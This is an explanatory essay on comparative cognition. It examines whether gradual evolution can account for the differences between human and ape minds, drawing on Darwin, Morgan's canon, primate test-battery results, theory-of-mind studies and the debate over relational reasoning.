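# Can gradual evolution explain the large cognitive differences between species?

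## What Darwin claimed and what "gradual" means

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. All three descend from one extinct species, which biologists call the last common ancestor. The chimpanzee line has evolved for as long as the human line since the two split, so that ancestor was not a chimpanzee. Living people and their extinct relatives on the human line are called hominins. Humans build telescopes and write proofs, and chimpanzees do neither. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what that difference consists of and whether the ordinary small variations between parents and children could have produced it.

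The University of Washington's report (2025) on the genome study *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dates the split to about 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives 6 to 8 million. At an assumed round figure of 25 years per generation, the newer estimate equals 220,000 to 252,000 generations, or roughly a quarter of a million.

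In each of those generations, children resembled their parents about as closely as children do now. Change is gradual when each generation differs only slightly from the one before, however large the total change. Gradual change can be fast for a while and then nearly stop. Its opposite is saltation, a large change that appears in one or a very few generations. If hominin evolution was gradual, the large mental difference between the two living species did not appear in any single generation. Spread evenly over 250,000 generations, the difference would come to one part in 250,000 per generation, far too little for any test to detect between a mother and her daughter.

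### Darwin's claim, and why he wanted it

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that humans and other species shared an extinct ancestor. For the body, he could cite the anatomist Thomas Huxley, who had argued that humans differ less from the higher apes than those apes differ from the lowest primates. The obvious objection was that, whatever bones and embryos showed, the mental difference was so great that the conclusion must be wrong. Even Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, had come to doubt that it could explain the human mind.

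Darwin thought the difference between human and animal minds was immense, and would remain so even if someone improved an ape as much as breeders have improved the dog over the wolf. But he wrote that the difference was "one of degree and not of kind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) traces modern research on animal minds back to that thesis. Two species differ in degree when both have the same ability in different amounts, and in kind when one has an ability that the other lacks altogether.

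His reason was that if no other creature had possessed any mental power, or if human powers had been wholly different in nature from those of animals, people could never have convinced themselves that the human faculties developed gradually. This is a claim about evidence. Without surviving partial forms, nobody would have had good grounds to believe in gradual development, but Darwin did not say it would have been impossible. Minds do not fossilise, so he used living animals as a substitute for a record of ancestral minds.

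So Darwin set out to show that the grounds existed. He argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate animals fill it. He collected cases of memory, curiosity, tool use and apparent reasoning in dogs, monkeys and birds. He also ranked human peoples from "savages" up to Newton and argued from the gradations he thought he saw. That argument has no standing now, and the rest of his case doesn't depend on it. His comparison with human infants was better. A newborn has no power of abstraction and an adult does, and Darwin asked at what age it arrives, which nobody can state exactly.

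Infant development seems to be a problem for Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree, because a child appears to gain abilities it once lacked. Darwin may have partly recognized this. He allowed that if powers such as abstraction or self-consciousness did prove unique to humans, they might be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, with language largely responsible. This position is much less rigid than his often-quoted claim that the difference is only one of degree.

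### Three claims under one name

People who say that human and animal minds are "continuous" may mean any of three things. The first is that each generation since the last common ancestor has differed only slightly from its parents. The second is that for every human ability, some other living species has a partial form of it. The third is that human minds now differ from animal minds only in degree, with more of what other animals have and nothing else. Darwin held all three, though he hedged about abstraction, and they are easy to confuse.

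A gradual history does not imply that the resulting difference is only one of amount. Consider a pan of water heated over a steady flame at sea level. Between 20 °C and 99 °C the water only gets hotter, which is a difference of amount. At 100 °C the same flame begins to turn the liquid into vapour, which expands to fill whatever space it has, as liquid water does not. Steady heating has given the water a property it lacked before.

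The boiling analogy shows only that someone can accept gradual descent and, without contradiction, deny that the difference is just one of amount. Whether anything in hominin evolution resembled a boiling point is a factual question about brains and societies, which the analogy can't settle.

Whether a difference is one of degree or kind depends on how it is described. A physicist might say that steam and water differ only in degree, because they are the same molecules moving faster and further apart in steam. That is right as a description of molecules, but steam also fills a room while water stays in the pan, and under that description they differ in kind. A dispute about degree and kind can go on for a long time if one side is describing nerve cells while the other describes what the animal can do.

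Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), Darwin's best-known recent critics, argue in *Darwin's mistake* for a deep break between human and animal minds, but they also hold that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. They mean a functional break, a difference in what the two kinds of mind can do. *Sudden impact* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, initially describes their abstract as a claim of saltation, but then cites their footnote saying that all biological differences are ultimately of degree and that both sorts of mind evolved by standard mechanisms. In a reply to commentators the same year, Penn and colleagues placed their hypothesis closer to Darwin's own views than to those of many of their contemporaries.

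One objection in the post is that selection can only work on traits that already exist, so it is unclear what selection worked on if some human ability is truly one of a kind. Part of the answer is that gradual descent requires every human ability to have grown out of something in an ancestor, but that precursor need not have been a weaker version of the same ability. Bird wings, for example, evolved from forelimbs and bat wings from lengthened fingers, even though forelimbs did not already provide a little flight. This only shows that a path could exist, and anyone who claims a difference in kind still has to explain the steps.

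Gradual descent also does not guarantee that intermediate forms survive. A reader of the same blog pointed out that if every bat species but one died out, the survivor's flight would still have an evolutionary origin. The intermediate hominins are all extinct, so the absence of a half-human mind among living animals is weak evidence that none ever existed.

The reverse inferences also fail. If a single mutation doubled a child's memory, that would be saltation, but the result would be a difference of degree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even if each human ability were found in some other species, humans might still be distinctive in having all of them together, because cognition comes from the way abilities interact.

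### Apes, crows and where a similarity comes from

When another animal has a partial form of a human ability, both species may have inherited it from a shared ancestor, or each may have evolved it separately. Biologists call the second case convergent evolution, and wings are the standard example. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but the insect wing is an outgrowth of the outer skeleton rather than a limb.

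Humans and chimpanzees both use tools, and are usually thought to have inherited the ability from their last common ancestor. New Caledonian crows also select tools that they will need later. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived much earlier, and most of its descendants lack this ability, so crows are usually thought to have evolved it independently.

These two findings help explain the human mind in different ways. A trait that humans and chimpanzees both inherited is evidence about the mind from which the hominin line started. A crow's skill isn't evidence about that mind, but it may show that evolution can reach a similar result from a different starting point, and it can sometimes help test a theory about why. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago, and they don't bother with a worm that will have spoiled. Cuttlefish appear to keep track of similar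 facts about their meals, although their line separated from that of the vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Alexandra Schnell and colleagues use such cases to test the popular theory that complex thinking evolved to cope with life in complicated social groups. Many cephalopods, the group that includes cuttlefish and octopuses, live short and solitary lives. If they turn out to reason about causes, social life cannot be the only thing that produces such reasoning.

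The distinction also affects the claim that every human ability has a partial form in some living animal. For example, humans are the only primates capable of vocal imitation, but seals can do it too. Seals therefore satisfy the claim as worded, but they do not support the idea that human speech grew out of some vocal imitation in the last common ancestor. A partial form of an ability in an ape supports Darwin's argument far more than a better form in a seal.

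Some researchers doubt that crows and apes share a mental ability at all. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, a 2025 review, Barton and Barrett object to calling crows "feathered apes". They note that nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows, and take this as a sign that psychologists have based their list of abilities on humans and then looked for those abilities in other animals. They argue that an animal's senses and ways of moving are part of its cognition, so two animals with very different bodies may solve the same problem by processes with little in common. Complicated behaviour does not require a complicated mechanism. This is a fair warning about crows, but it applies less to chimpanzees, whose bodies and brains are much more like ours.

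### How researchers infer a thought from an action

Anyone who says that a species has little or none of some ability is inferring a mental process from behaviour. Darwin drew such inferences freely. For example, he counted as reasoning the behaviour of a retriever whose owner, a Mr Colquhoun, had wounded two wild ducks that fell on the far side of a stream. The dog tried to bring both back at once and could not. She then killed one, although she had never before harmed a bird, carried the other across and went back for the dead one.

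The British biologist and psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought that observers reached such conclusions too easily. In 1894 he proposed the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that observers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His example was Tony, a fox terrier who let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may have understood how the latch worked, or he may only have linked that spot on the gate with getting into the road and pushed there. The second explanation needs only associative learning, in which an animal connects two things that have occurred together or repeats an action that has been rewarded. A cat in a puzzle box learns this way. It tries many movements until one happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it makes that movement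 sooner.

Caution is justified partly because people readily see minds in things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all of them described fights and chases. Reading human thought into animals is called anthropomorphism, and it is more tempting with animals than with shapes. According to historical work by Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, Morgan also reasoned that higher faculties should be rarer in nature because they evolve from lower ones, so a careful observer should expect the lower faculty unless there is evidence against it. On this account, the canon is based on how common the faculties are likely to be, rather than on a preference for simplicity.

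Critics answer that the canon guards against crediting animals with human-like capacities they lack, but makes researchers more likely to deny capacities that animals have. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call this second error "anthropectomy" and see no reason to fear it less than the first. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the refusal to consider shared traits "anthropodenial". The canon can also make reasoning circular. Irina Mikhalevich points out that if researchers choose associative learning as the explanation whenever it fits the data, it will look widespread, and they will then use that as a reason to choose it again.

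De Waal's positive argument depends on ancestry. When two closely related species behave alike, the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes is that both inherited the same mental process, even a sophisticated one. This is a serious reason to think that chimpanzees who behave like humans share our mental processes, but hardly a reason to think the same of crows, since their similarity to us would have evolved separately in any case.

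Appeals to simplicity often fail to settle which explanation is right. In several experiments, chimpanzees took account of what a rival could see before deciding whether to go for food. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call inferred that chimpanzees understand seeing, because otherwise they would need a separate learned rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk inferred that chimpanzees only track behaviour, such as which way a body faces, because an animal that reads minds would have to track behaviour too and then take a further step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both pairs claimed to have the simplest explanation of the same results.

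Disputes like this affect whether a difference between species is judged to be one of degree or of kind. If the standard of evidence for animals is very high, a small amount of an ability is recorded as none, and a difference of degree looks like a difference in kind. A very low standard lets a trick learned by association count as early reasoning. Morgan wanted his readers to apply the same suspicion to people, since much of human behaviour also depends on simple, unconscious processes. That advice is harder to follow than his canon. In 1999 Povinelli and colleagues had chimpanzees and young children use an experimenter's gaze to find a hidden reward. When the experimenter faced the right place but looked above it, the chimpanzees still found the reward and the children chose at random. The researchers took the children's failure as a sign of a more advanced mind, reasoning that the children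 had understood that the adult was not attending to the hiding place. They may have been right, but it is hard to imagine anyone interpreting a chimpanzee's failure the same way.

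## How humans and other animals compare on the same tests

Povinelli's group could interpret the children's failure as a sign of a better mind partly because they had only one result. A battery of many tasks with fixed scoring rules leaves less room for interpretation. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not started school. No comparative psychologist had tested so many great apes before, and much of the later argument about human and ape minds starts from these scores.

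### One battery, many species

The Primate Cognition Test Battery has 16 tasks, ten of which deal with physical things. In the spatial tasks, an experimenter hides food under one of three cups and then swaps the cups or turns the tray, and the subject has to point to the cup with the food. In the quantity tasks, the subject chooses the larger of two amounts of food. The causal tasks include shaking two cups so the subject can tell from the rattle which one holds a peanut, choosing which piece of cloth to pull to bring a reward within reach, and using a stick as a rake.

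The six social tasks all involve a human partner. Depending on the task, she may open a plastic tube while the subject watches, or show the subject which cup holds food by looking or pointing at it. She may turn her back, so that the subject has to attract her attention before it can get a reward. She may look up at the ceiling to see whether the subject looks up too, or try and fail to open one of two cups before the subject chooses between them.

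On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each averaged about 68 per cent correct and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74 per cent and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. The averages combine tasks with different chances of guessing correctly, some with two cups and some with three, so they are useful mainly for comparing species.

The children's lead over the apes varied between tests, which counts against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues instead proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human children develop a special set of social skills early, for taking part in a cultural group and learning from it, and that these skills are the main source of humans' other cognitive advantages.

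The tie on the physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have roughly a chimpanzee's physical skills, according to a passage from the journal *Science* in Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). A tie was therefore likely, though not one to expect at age ten. The choice of age doesn't explain the same children's large lead on the social tasks. But it leaves open the possibility that humans' social skills mature sooner and their physical skills surpass those of chimpanzees later, in which case the social skills need not cause the physical ones.

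Other comparisons at the same age also support the tie. Barth and Call (2006), in *Tracking the displacement of objects*, gave six hidden-object tasks to 24 great apes and 24 30-month-old children. The two groups did about equally well on most tasks, but the apes did better when the cups changed places. Seed (2010) describes a subtler skill in apes and rhesus macaques. When they see one kind of object go into a hiding place and then pull out a different kind, they keep searching, as though they knew the first object must still be there.

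*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers later gave all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four parrot species. Bonobos performed much like chimpanzees. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons on all 16 tasks. Before testing, they worked out what different evolutionary histories would predict. If cognition in general had improved as brains grew, monkeys should do worse than apes on every task. If mainly social skill had improved as brains grew, monkeys should do worse on the social tasks. If social skill had increased sharply only in the human line, monkeys and apes should perform similarly.

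Chimpanzees and macaques performed similarly overall. The chimpanzees did better on spatial understanding and tool use, but not on any of the social tasks. *The lemur baseline* tested three species of lemur, whose brains are much smaller still. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks and about as well on the social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported that these birds also did well.

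One explanation for why lemurs match chimpanzees on social tasks is that social skill stayed roughly level across the primates for tens of millions of years and then rose steeply among hominins. That would still be gradual change, only fast. Another is that a test battery built around the skills of human toddlers may fail to separate a lemur from an ape. Schmitt and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but name the second as a limitation, since the tasks were meant to tap human skills and might underestimate both what the animals can do and how much they differ. An earlier analysis that pooled many experiments had found great apes clearly ahead of other primates. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that such comparisons overstate the apes' advantage, because laboratories often compare highly trained apes with untrained monkeys. Even so, the lemurs' results make it hard to rule out that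 the battery misses real differences between species.

### How many trials a species needs

Another way to compare species is to measure how much practice each one needs to learn the same rule. In oddity learning, the subject sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. Stricter versions use new objects on every trial, because an animal that kept seeing the same objects could memorise which one had the food.

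| Subjects | Trials to reach 90% correct | Compared with chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 | |
| Monkeys | 3,508 | about 1.6 times as many |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 | |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 | about one eleventh |
| Children aged 6 | 96 | about one twenty-third |

The counts appear in a 2024 review by Cantlon and Piantadosi, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that humans differ from other primates mainly in information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They describe 203 trials as "one fifth" of the chimpanzee figure of 2,208, but it is about one eleventh, which favours their argument more.

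The animal and human counts come from different experiments. In 1966, researchers trained three cats, three raccoons, three monkeys and three chimpanzees with identical objects and procedures, and gave up on any animal that had not succeeded after 4,800 trials. The chimpanzees did better than the monkeys as a group, but the two groups overlapped. For the children, Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a one-page paper on chimpanzees and children that P. N. Strong published in 1967. They might have based "one fifth" on a chimpanzee figure from that paper, but no single figure fits both their fractions. "One fifth" would imply about 1,015 trials, and "one twentieth", their fraction for the six-year-olds, about 1,920, so "one fifth" is probably a slip.

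The large variation in trial counts between experiments is a more serious problem. Thomas and Frost (1983) report counts for a harder kind of oddity problem, in which the objects also differ in ways the animal has to ignore. Apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. Those apes mastered the harder problem in less than a third of the trials the 1966 chimpanzees needed for the easier one. Earlier training and procedure can evidently change a count severalfold, so a ratio of eleven between two experiments should carry a wide margin of error. The ranking of the species is more reliable, because apes did better than monkeys in both comparisons.

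The children's advantage also depends on what they are told. In *Children's Performance on "Animal Tests" of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) gave children aged 16 months to eight and a half years the wordless version of the test made for monkeys. Children under about six did worse than the older ones, who did as well as adults. When the researchers explained the rule in words, the struggling children learned it quickly. A chimpanzee can't be told the rule this way, so it has to keep guessing. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the human lead partly to instruction and partly to faster learning.

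Other tests show whether an animal has learned a general strategy or only the answer to one problem. In a learning-set test, food lies under the same one of two objects for several trials, then two new objects replace them, and this repeats for hundreds of problems. The first choice in each problem can only be a guess. An animal that has learned the strategy will choose correctly from the second trial on, by staying with the first object it chose if there was food under it and switching if there wasn't. Medin (1972) describes Harry Harlow's original experiment of 1949, in which monkeys worked through 344 such problems. They were right on 52 per cent of second trials in the first eight problems, barely above chance, and on nearly all of them by the end. In the later studies that Cantlon and Piantadosi review, apes learn such strategies faster than Old World monkeys, Old World monkeys learn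 them faster than lemurs and their relatives, and young children learn them in a fraction of the trials that apes and monkeys need.

In reversal learning, the experimenter waits until the animal reliably picks the object with food, then moves the food to the other object. Apes tend to catch on to the idea of reversing and switch faster each time. Lemurs can learn the original sets quickly, but at every reversal they have to unlearn one association and build up the opposite one. Both animals end up choosing correctly, and Cantlon and Piantadosi see this as a case where a difference in the amount of learning capacity produces a difference in how the animal solves the problem.

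These results are a problem for the view that the human advantage began as a specifically social one, because the tests with wooden blocks don't require understanding other people, and the children are still far ahead. The problem is limited, though, since a child who has played sorting games already has some idea of what an adult might want, and that is social knowledge. Ranking species by speed also faces an old objection. Thomas (1980) argued in *Evolution of Intelligence* that such comparisons inevitably mix intellectual abilities with others. These could include eyesight, appetite and patience. A raccoon that fails 4,800 times may be poor at rules, or it may not look at objects the way a primate does.

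### Other minds, evidence and pretence

Theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do from what they want, know or believe. Apes and some monkeys clearly understand something about others' goals. Laland and Seed (2021) report in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that chimpanzees and capuchins wait patiently for a person who is trying to hand over food but can't, and soon give up on one who could but won't. The animal gets no food in either case, so it must be responding to something other than the outcome.

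False beliefs are harder to track. For example, a girl leaves a toy in a box, someone moves it while she is out, and she comes back expecting it to be in the box. To predict where she will look, an observer has to set aside where the toy really is. Most children can answer questions about such a story by about age four. Apes can't answer questions, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) followed their eye movements. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person saw an object being hidden but didn't see it being removed. Of the apes that looked at either hiding place before he acted, most looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect the object to be.

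Povinelli and Vonk's objection about seeing could also apply to this result. The apes may have known only that people go back to where they last saw an object. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tested this with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had handled a version that really was solid, and others a version that they could see through from close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a person stood behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. Only the apes that knew the barrier as solid expected the person behind it to search in the wrong place. Because both groups saw the same film, a rule about visible behaviour does not easily explain the difference. However, the study measured only where the apes looked on a screen. Apes do much less consistently when they have to act on another's false belief, and laboratories have had trouble repeating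 some similar findings in human infants.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think species differ in the breadth and depth of their theory of mind. In their view, animals' knowledge of others is shallow and tied to concrete features of the scene, such as the direction of a gaze, rather than to inner states such as ignorance or surprise. They add that children develop theory of mind slowly, along with memory, reasoning and experience, which counts against the idea that it is an inborn module that switches on.

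*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) directly tested whether apes can recognise ignorance in others, using three male bonobos at a research centre in Iowa. One person hid a treat under one of several cups while the bonobo watched. A partner sat opposite, sometimes able to see the hiding and sometimes behind a screen. The partner then waited ten seconds before doing anything, and if he found the treat, the bonobo got it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen the hiding. A bonobo with no sense of what his partner knew should have pointed equally in both conditions. The three may instead have learned to point whenever a screen had been in the way, which is difficult to rule out with so few animals, all long used to people. Even so, the result fits badly with the idea that apes cannot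 recognise ignorance in others.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees revise their own beliefs when they get new evidence. At a sanctuary in Uganda, chimpanzees chose between boxes, one of which held food. They got a clue favouring one box, chose, then got a clue favouring the other and could change their choice. Some clues were strong, such as a view of the food, and some were weak, such as a rattling sound. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker.

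Chimpanzees could do that just by habitually following the best clue, so the later experiments made this habit less useful. In one, the chimpanzees learned that an earlier clue had been misleading, for example because the rattle had come from a stone or the food behind the window was only a picture. They then became more willing to give up the box that clue had pointed to. To do so, an animal has to connect its choice with the reason for it and notice when that reason fails. Some philosophers had thought that only creatures with language could do this. The experiment does not show whether chimpanzees reflect on their reasons in a way that people would recognise, or whether they can do it in situations that don't involve boxes and food.

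Apes also distinguish how things look from how they are. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2014) found this in 29 apes and 24 two-and-a-half-year-old children in *All Great Ape Species (Gorilla gorilla, Pan paniscus, Pan troglodytes, Pongo abelii)*. Pretence also requires keeping track of an object while knowing that it isn't there. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested this in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*. An experimenter mimed pouring juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then mimed emptying one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the cup that should still have held imaginary juice in 34 of 50 trials, or 68 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

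Kanzi might have thought there was real juice in the cup, so the researchers offered him a cup of real juice beside a cup of pretend juice. He took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. In a further version with an imaginary grape, he scored 69 per cent, close to his score in the first version. He was above chance each time but far from perfect. Two-year-olds pretend like this unprompted at tea parties, with invented guests and long stories. Kanzi had also lived among people all his life and learned to communicate with symbols, so he is a poor guide to what most bonobos do.

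### Causes and tools

In the trap-tube task, food lies in a clear tube with a hole, or trap, in its floor. The subject has to use a stick to push or pull the food out in the direction that avoids the trap. Apes and crows can learn to do this, especially if researchers simplify the apparatus, but it is less clear what they have learned. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that rooks and chimpanzees who have solved one tube can solve a similar one, but not one that works the same way and looks different. Young children also rely on habits such as always choosing the same side. At around four or five, they begin to solve tubes that the experimenter has turned or rebuilt.

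Laland and Seed find a similar pattern in tool choice. Primates reliably pick the tool with the right length, weight or solidity, but often fail when success depends on something less visible, such as gravity or support. Laland and Seed caution against concluding that apes know only what things look like when they work and have no idea of hidden causes. A task that overloads attention or working memory will hide whatever causal understanding the animal has. Adult humans also have a poor understanding of how even quite simple tools work, so the human standard in these arguments may be higher than most humans reach.

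Apes do better when the cause is easier to observe. Völter (2016), in *Great apes and children infer causal relations*, adapted the "blicket detector" from child psychology, a device that responds to some objects and not others. Subjects have to use the pattern of successes and failures to work out which object triggers it. Völter tested 23 apes and 60 children aged two and a half or three, and found that both groups could do this.

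Children and apes seem to differ on a task in which an experimenter drops a reward into a forked tube, and it can come out of either exit. Children of three or four learn to hold a hand under each exit. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf did not find this in apes, and suggested that humans are special in preparing for several possible futures at once. Laland and Seed find the idea attractive but say that it has limited support so far and that other interpretations are possible.

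Researchers have recorded animals using detached objects as tools in the wild in fewer than one per cent of genera, though the figure depends on the definition of tool use, which usually excludes nests and webs. Much of this tool use is fixed habit, as when a digger wasp closes its burrow with a stone. Only a handful of birds and primates use tools flexibly, with different tools for different goals. Chimpanzees have the largest known repertoire, with about 20 types of tool, including sticks whose ends they work into a brush. They may use up to five tools in sequence to reach a single goal.

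Animals rarely use one tool to make another. They mostly use one object directly on another, such as a stone on a nut. A person making a spear uses a stone to shape a blade, then fixes the blade to a shaft, and has to keep the hunt in mind throughout. In the early 1990s, Nicholas Toth and colleagues taught an ape named Kanzi to strike sharp flakes from a stone and use them to cut a cord and open a box of food. Kanzi had training and a model to copy, and wild chimpanzees do not appear to have developed this skill on their own. Cantlon and Piantadosi think animals are limited in how many steps they can nest inside one another, which they see as a difference of degree. Someone who thinks nesting itself is the new ability would call this a difference in kind.

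Children are less inventive with tools than this contrast suggests. Laland and Seed note that children use hooks and rakes from the age of one or two and have a large repertoire of tool use by five, almost all of it learned from other people. When children have to make a tool by themselves, for instance by bending a wire into a hook, as a New Caledonian crow has done, they don't seem to outdo other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine.

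### What such comparisons cannot settle

Most of these experiments use very few animals. The figure of 2,208 trials comes from three chimpanzees, and the finding on ignorance comes from three bonobos. How much this matters depends on the claim. One ape that follows a pretence is enough to refute the claim that no ape can. But testing whether apes on average are worse than children at reading intentions requires large samples, because a few gifted or well-trained individuals don't show the average. Members of the same species also vary considerably. In the harder oddity problem, the slowest monkey took more than twice as many trials as the fastest. Critics of ape research often cite a typical failure and its defenders an exceptional success, and both reports can be accurate.

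The apes in these studies have also had unusual upbringings, which may have affected their scores. Many sanctuary chimpanzees are orphans whose mothers were killed by hunters. In *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*, orphans did about as well on the cognitive tasks as young apes raised by their mothers, but with about a dozen animals in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) note that apes raised among humans are better at copying actions than apes raised by their mothers. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued that studies of this kind compare upbringings as much as species, because they compare children from family homes with apes from institutions.

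Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that even apes who receive more direct teaching than a child do not reach a child's level. This evidence suggests that upbringing explains part of the difference between the species but leaves much of it unexplained. No experiment can measure exactly how much upbringing contributes, because nobody can raise a chimpanzee as a human in every respect, and it would be unethical to raise a child as a chimpanzee.

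Human testers create a related difficulty. In the social half of the battery, children have to read the faces and hands of their own species, while apes have to read those of another. The standard reply is that humans also ran the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees kept up with the children, so general unease with people cannot explain the scores. But this does not rule out the possibility that a human glance is harder for an ape to read than for a child. Testing apes with ape partners would help. The experiments on what a rival can see did roughly that, and they produced some of the first good results for chimpanzees.

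Scoring can also favour humans. In the tube task, Schmitt and colleagues counted a monkey as successful only if it opened the tube by the demonstrator's method, so a monkey that got the food another way would have failed. That rule is defensible for measuring copying, but it builds a human preference into a measure of intelligence. The objection is weaker for oddity and reversal learning, which are scored by whether the subject chooses the object with food under it, and children are ahead on those tests too. A bias towards human habits may therefore exaggerate the children's lead on the social tasks without fully explaining it.

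Even on a perfectly fair test, a difference in scores wouldn't show which ability caused it, because every task draws on several abilities at once, as Laland and Seed point out. A chimpanzee that fails a trap-tube task may not understand cause, or may lose track of the food, or may be unable to resist pulling it towards itself. Later research, they also warn, has shown that every scientific attempt so far to isolate what is unique about human cognition claimed too much. Some of the tasks that come closest to isolating a single ability test relations between relations, and those who argue that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals regard these tasks as their best evidence.

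The children's upbringing also complicates the comparison. By two and a half, they have spent most of their waking lives with people who talk to them, show them things and hand them objects designed by others. This experience makes it easy to confuse two questions that MacLean (2016) separates: how accumulated culture has increased what humans can do together, and how humans became so cultural in the first place. He quotes the view that without culture, a person's cognitive skills would differ only a little from those of other great apes. If that is right, much of the children's lead comes from what they have learned, and the inherited difference is in whatever allowed them to learn it so quickly.

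## Reasoning about relations and language: the case for a difference in kind

The children and apes tied on the physical tasks overall, which Herrmann and colleagues took as a sign that humans differ from apes mainly in social skill. Penn points out in a set of lecture slides, *why are we so odd?*, that the children beat the apes on every causal task except the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues had noticed this too, and in their closing pages they acknowledged that humans might specialise in understanding unobserved causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

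Penn and colleagues go further and treat language and reasoning about causes and thoughts as uses of one ability. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another or one monkey dominating another, but deny that any animal compares relations by their structure. A preschool child can see that a bird goes with its nest as a dog goes with its doghouse. The likeness is in the roles, since in each pair one thing lives in the other, even though a bird doesn't look like a dog or a nest like a doghouse.

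A baboon might recognise mothers by their age, their smell or the infants they carry. To grasp what a grandmother is, it would have to treat "mother of" as a role that any female can fill, and then apply it twice. Penn and colleagues found no evidence that any animal does this. They proposed the relational reinterpretation hypothesis, that humans kept the perceptual abilities they share with other animals and gained a further system that redescribes what they perceive in terms of roles. On this view, an ape that solves one trap tube but fails a different-looking one did not see that the two are alike in structure.

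They argue for a single system partly because language, theory of mind and causal reasoning all seem to require comparing relations, and it would be unlikely for one species to evolve each of them separately within a few million years while no other species evolved any. They say the system is necessary for these abilities but not sufficient. In a commentary on the article, Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers replied that humans have many distinctive ways of learning, and that reasoning about relations between relations is not what these have in common.

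### What a physical symbol system is

Penn and colleagues compare the extra human ability to a physical symbol system, a term from computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Such a system works by combining and rearranging symbols according to rules, as an ordinary computer does. The symbols keep their identity when they combine. The thought "John loves Mary" contains separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and also specifies who loves whom. If John and Mary change places, the same symbols form a different thought.

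A physical symbol system stores roles separately from whoever fills them, so it can apply a rule to the roles alone. For example, if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, whoever they are. The same rule works for "older than" but not for "loves", and the system can keep track of which relations allow the inference.

Animals have some of these features. A scrub jay can update its memory of where it hid one piece of food without losing track of the rest. An animal that can think of one rival dominating another can probably also think of the reverse. Penn and colleagues conclude that animal thoughts have parts and structure, and that association alone can't explain them. Later work supports this. In *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* (2022), Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues report that baboons can learn to connect a cue with everything that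 isn't blue, which seems to require combining a colour with a negation. But Penn and colleagues think animals don't explicitly separate a role from whatever fills it.

In "Darwin's Mistake," Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that the human brain only approximates a symbol processor, but does so much more closely than other brains. Edward Wasserman, who studies concept learning in pigeons and monkeys, asked how they could claim a difference in kind and then describe it as a matter of degree. They answered that the two descriptions apply at different levels. Brains may approximate the features of a symbol system to different degrees, and past some point a closer approximation produces a kind of reasoning that other animals don't have.

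Penn and colleagues reject a comparison between the emergence of human cognition and water freezing as it cools. They argue that human and animal brains clearly differ in more than one quantity. Part of their evidence is LISA, a computer model of analogy developed by John Hummel and Holyoak. LISA marks which item fills which role by making the units for both fire in step. This requires adding machinery to a simpler network, and Penn and colleagues take the difficulty of building that machinery as a hint that a larger brain would not have been enough to produce human reasoning about relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi, by contrast, think that more information capacity was enough.

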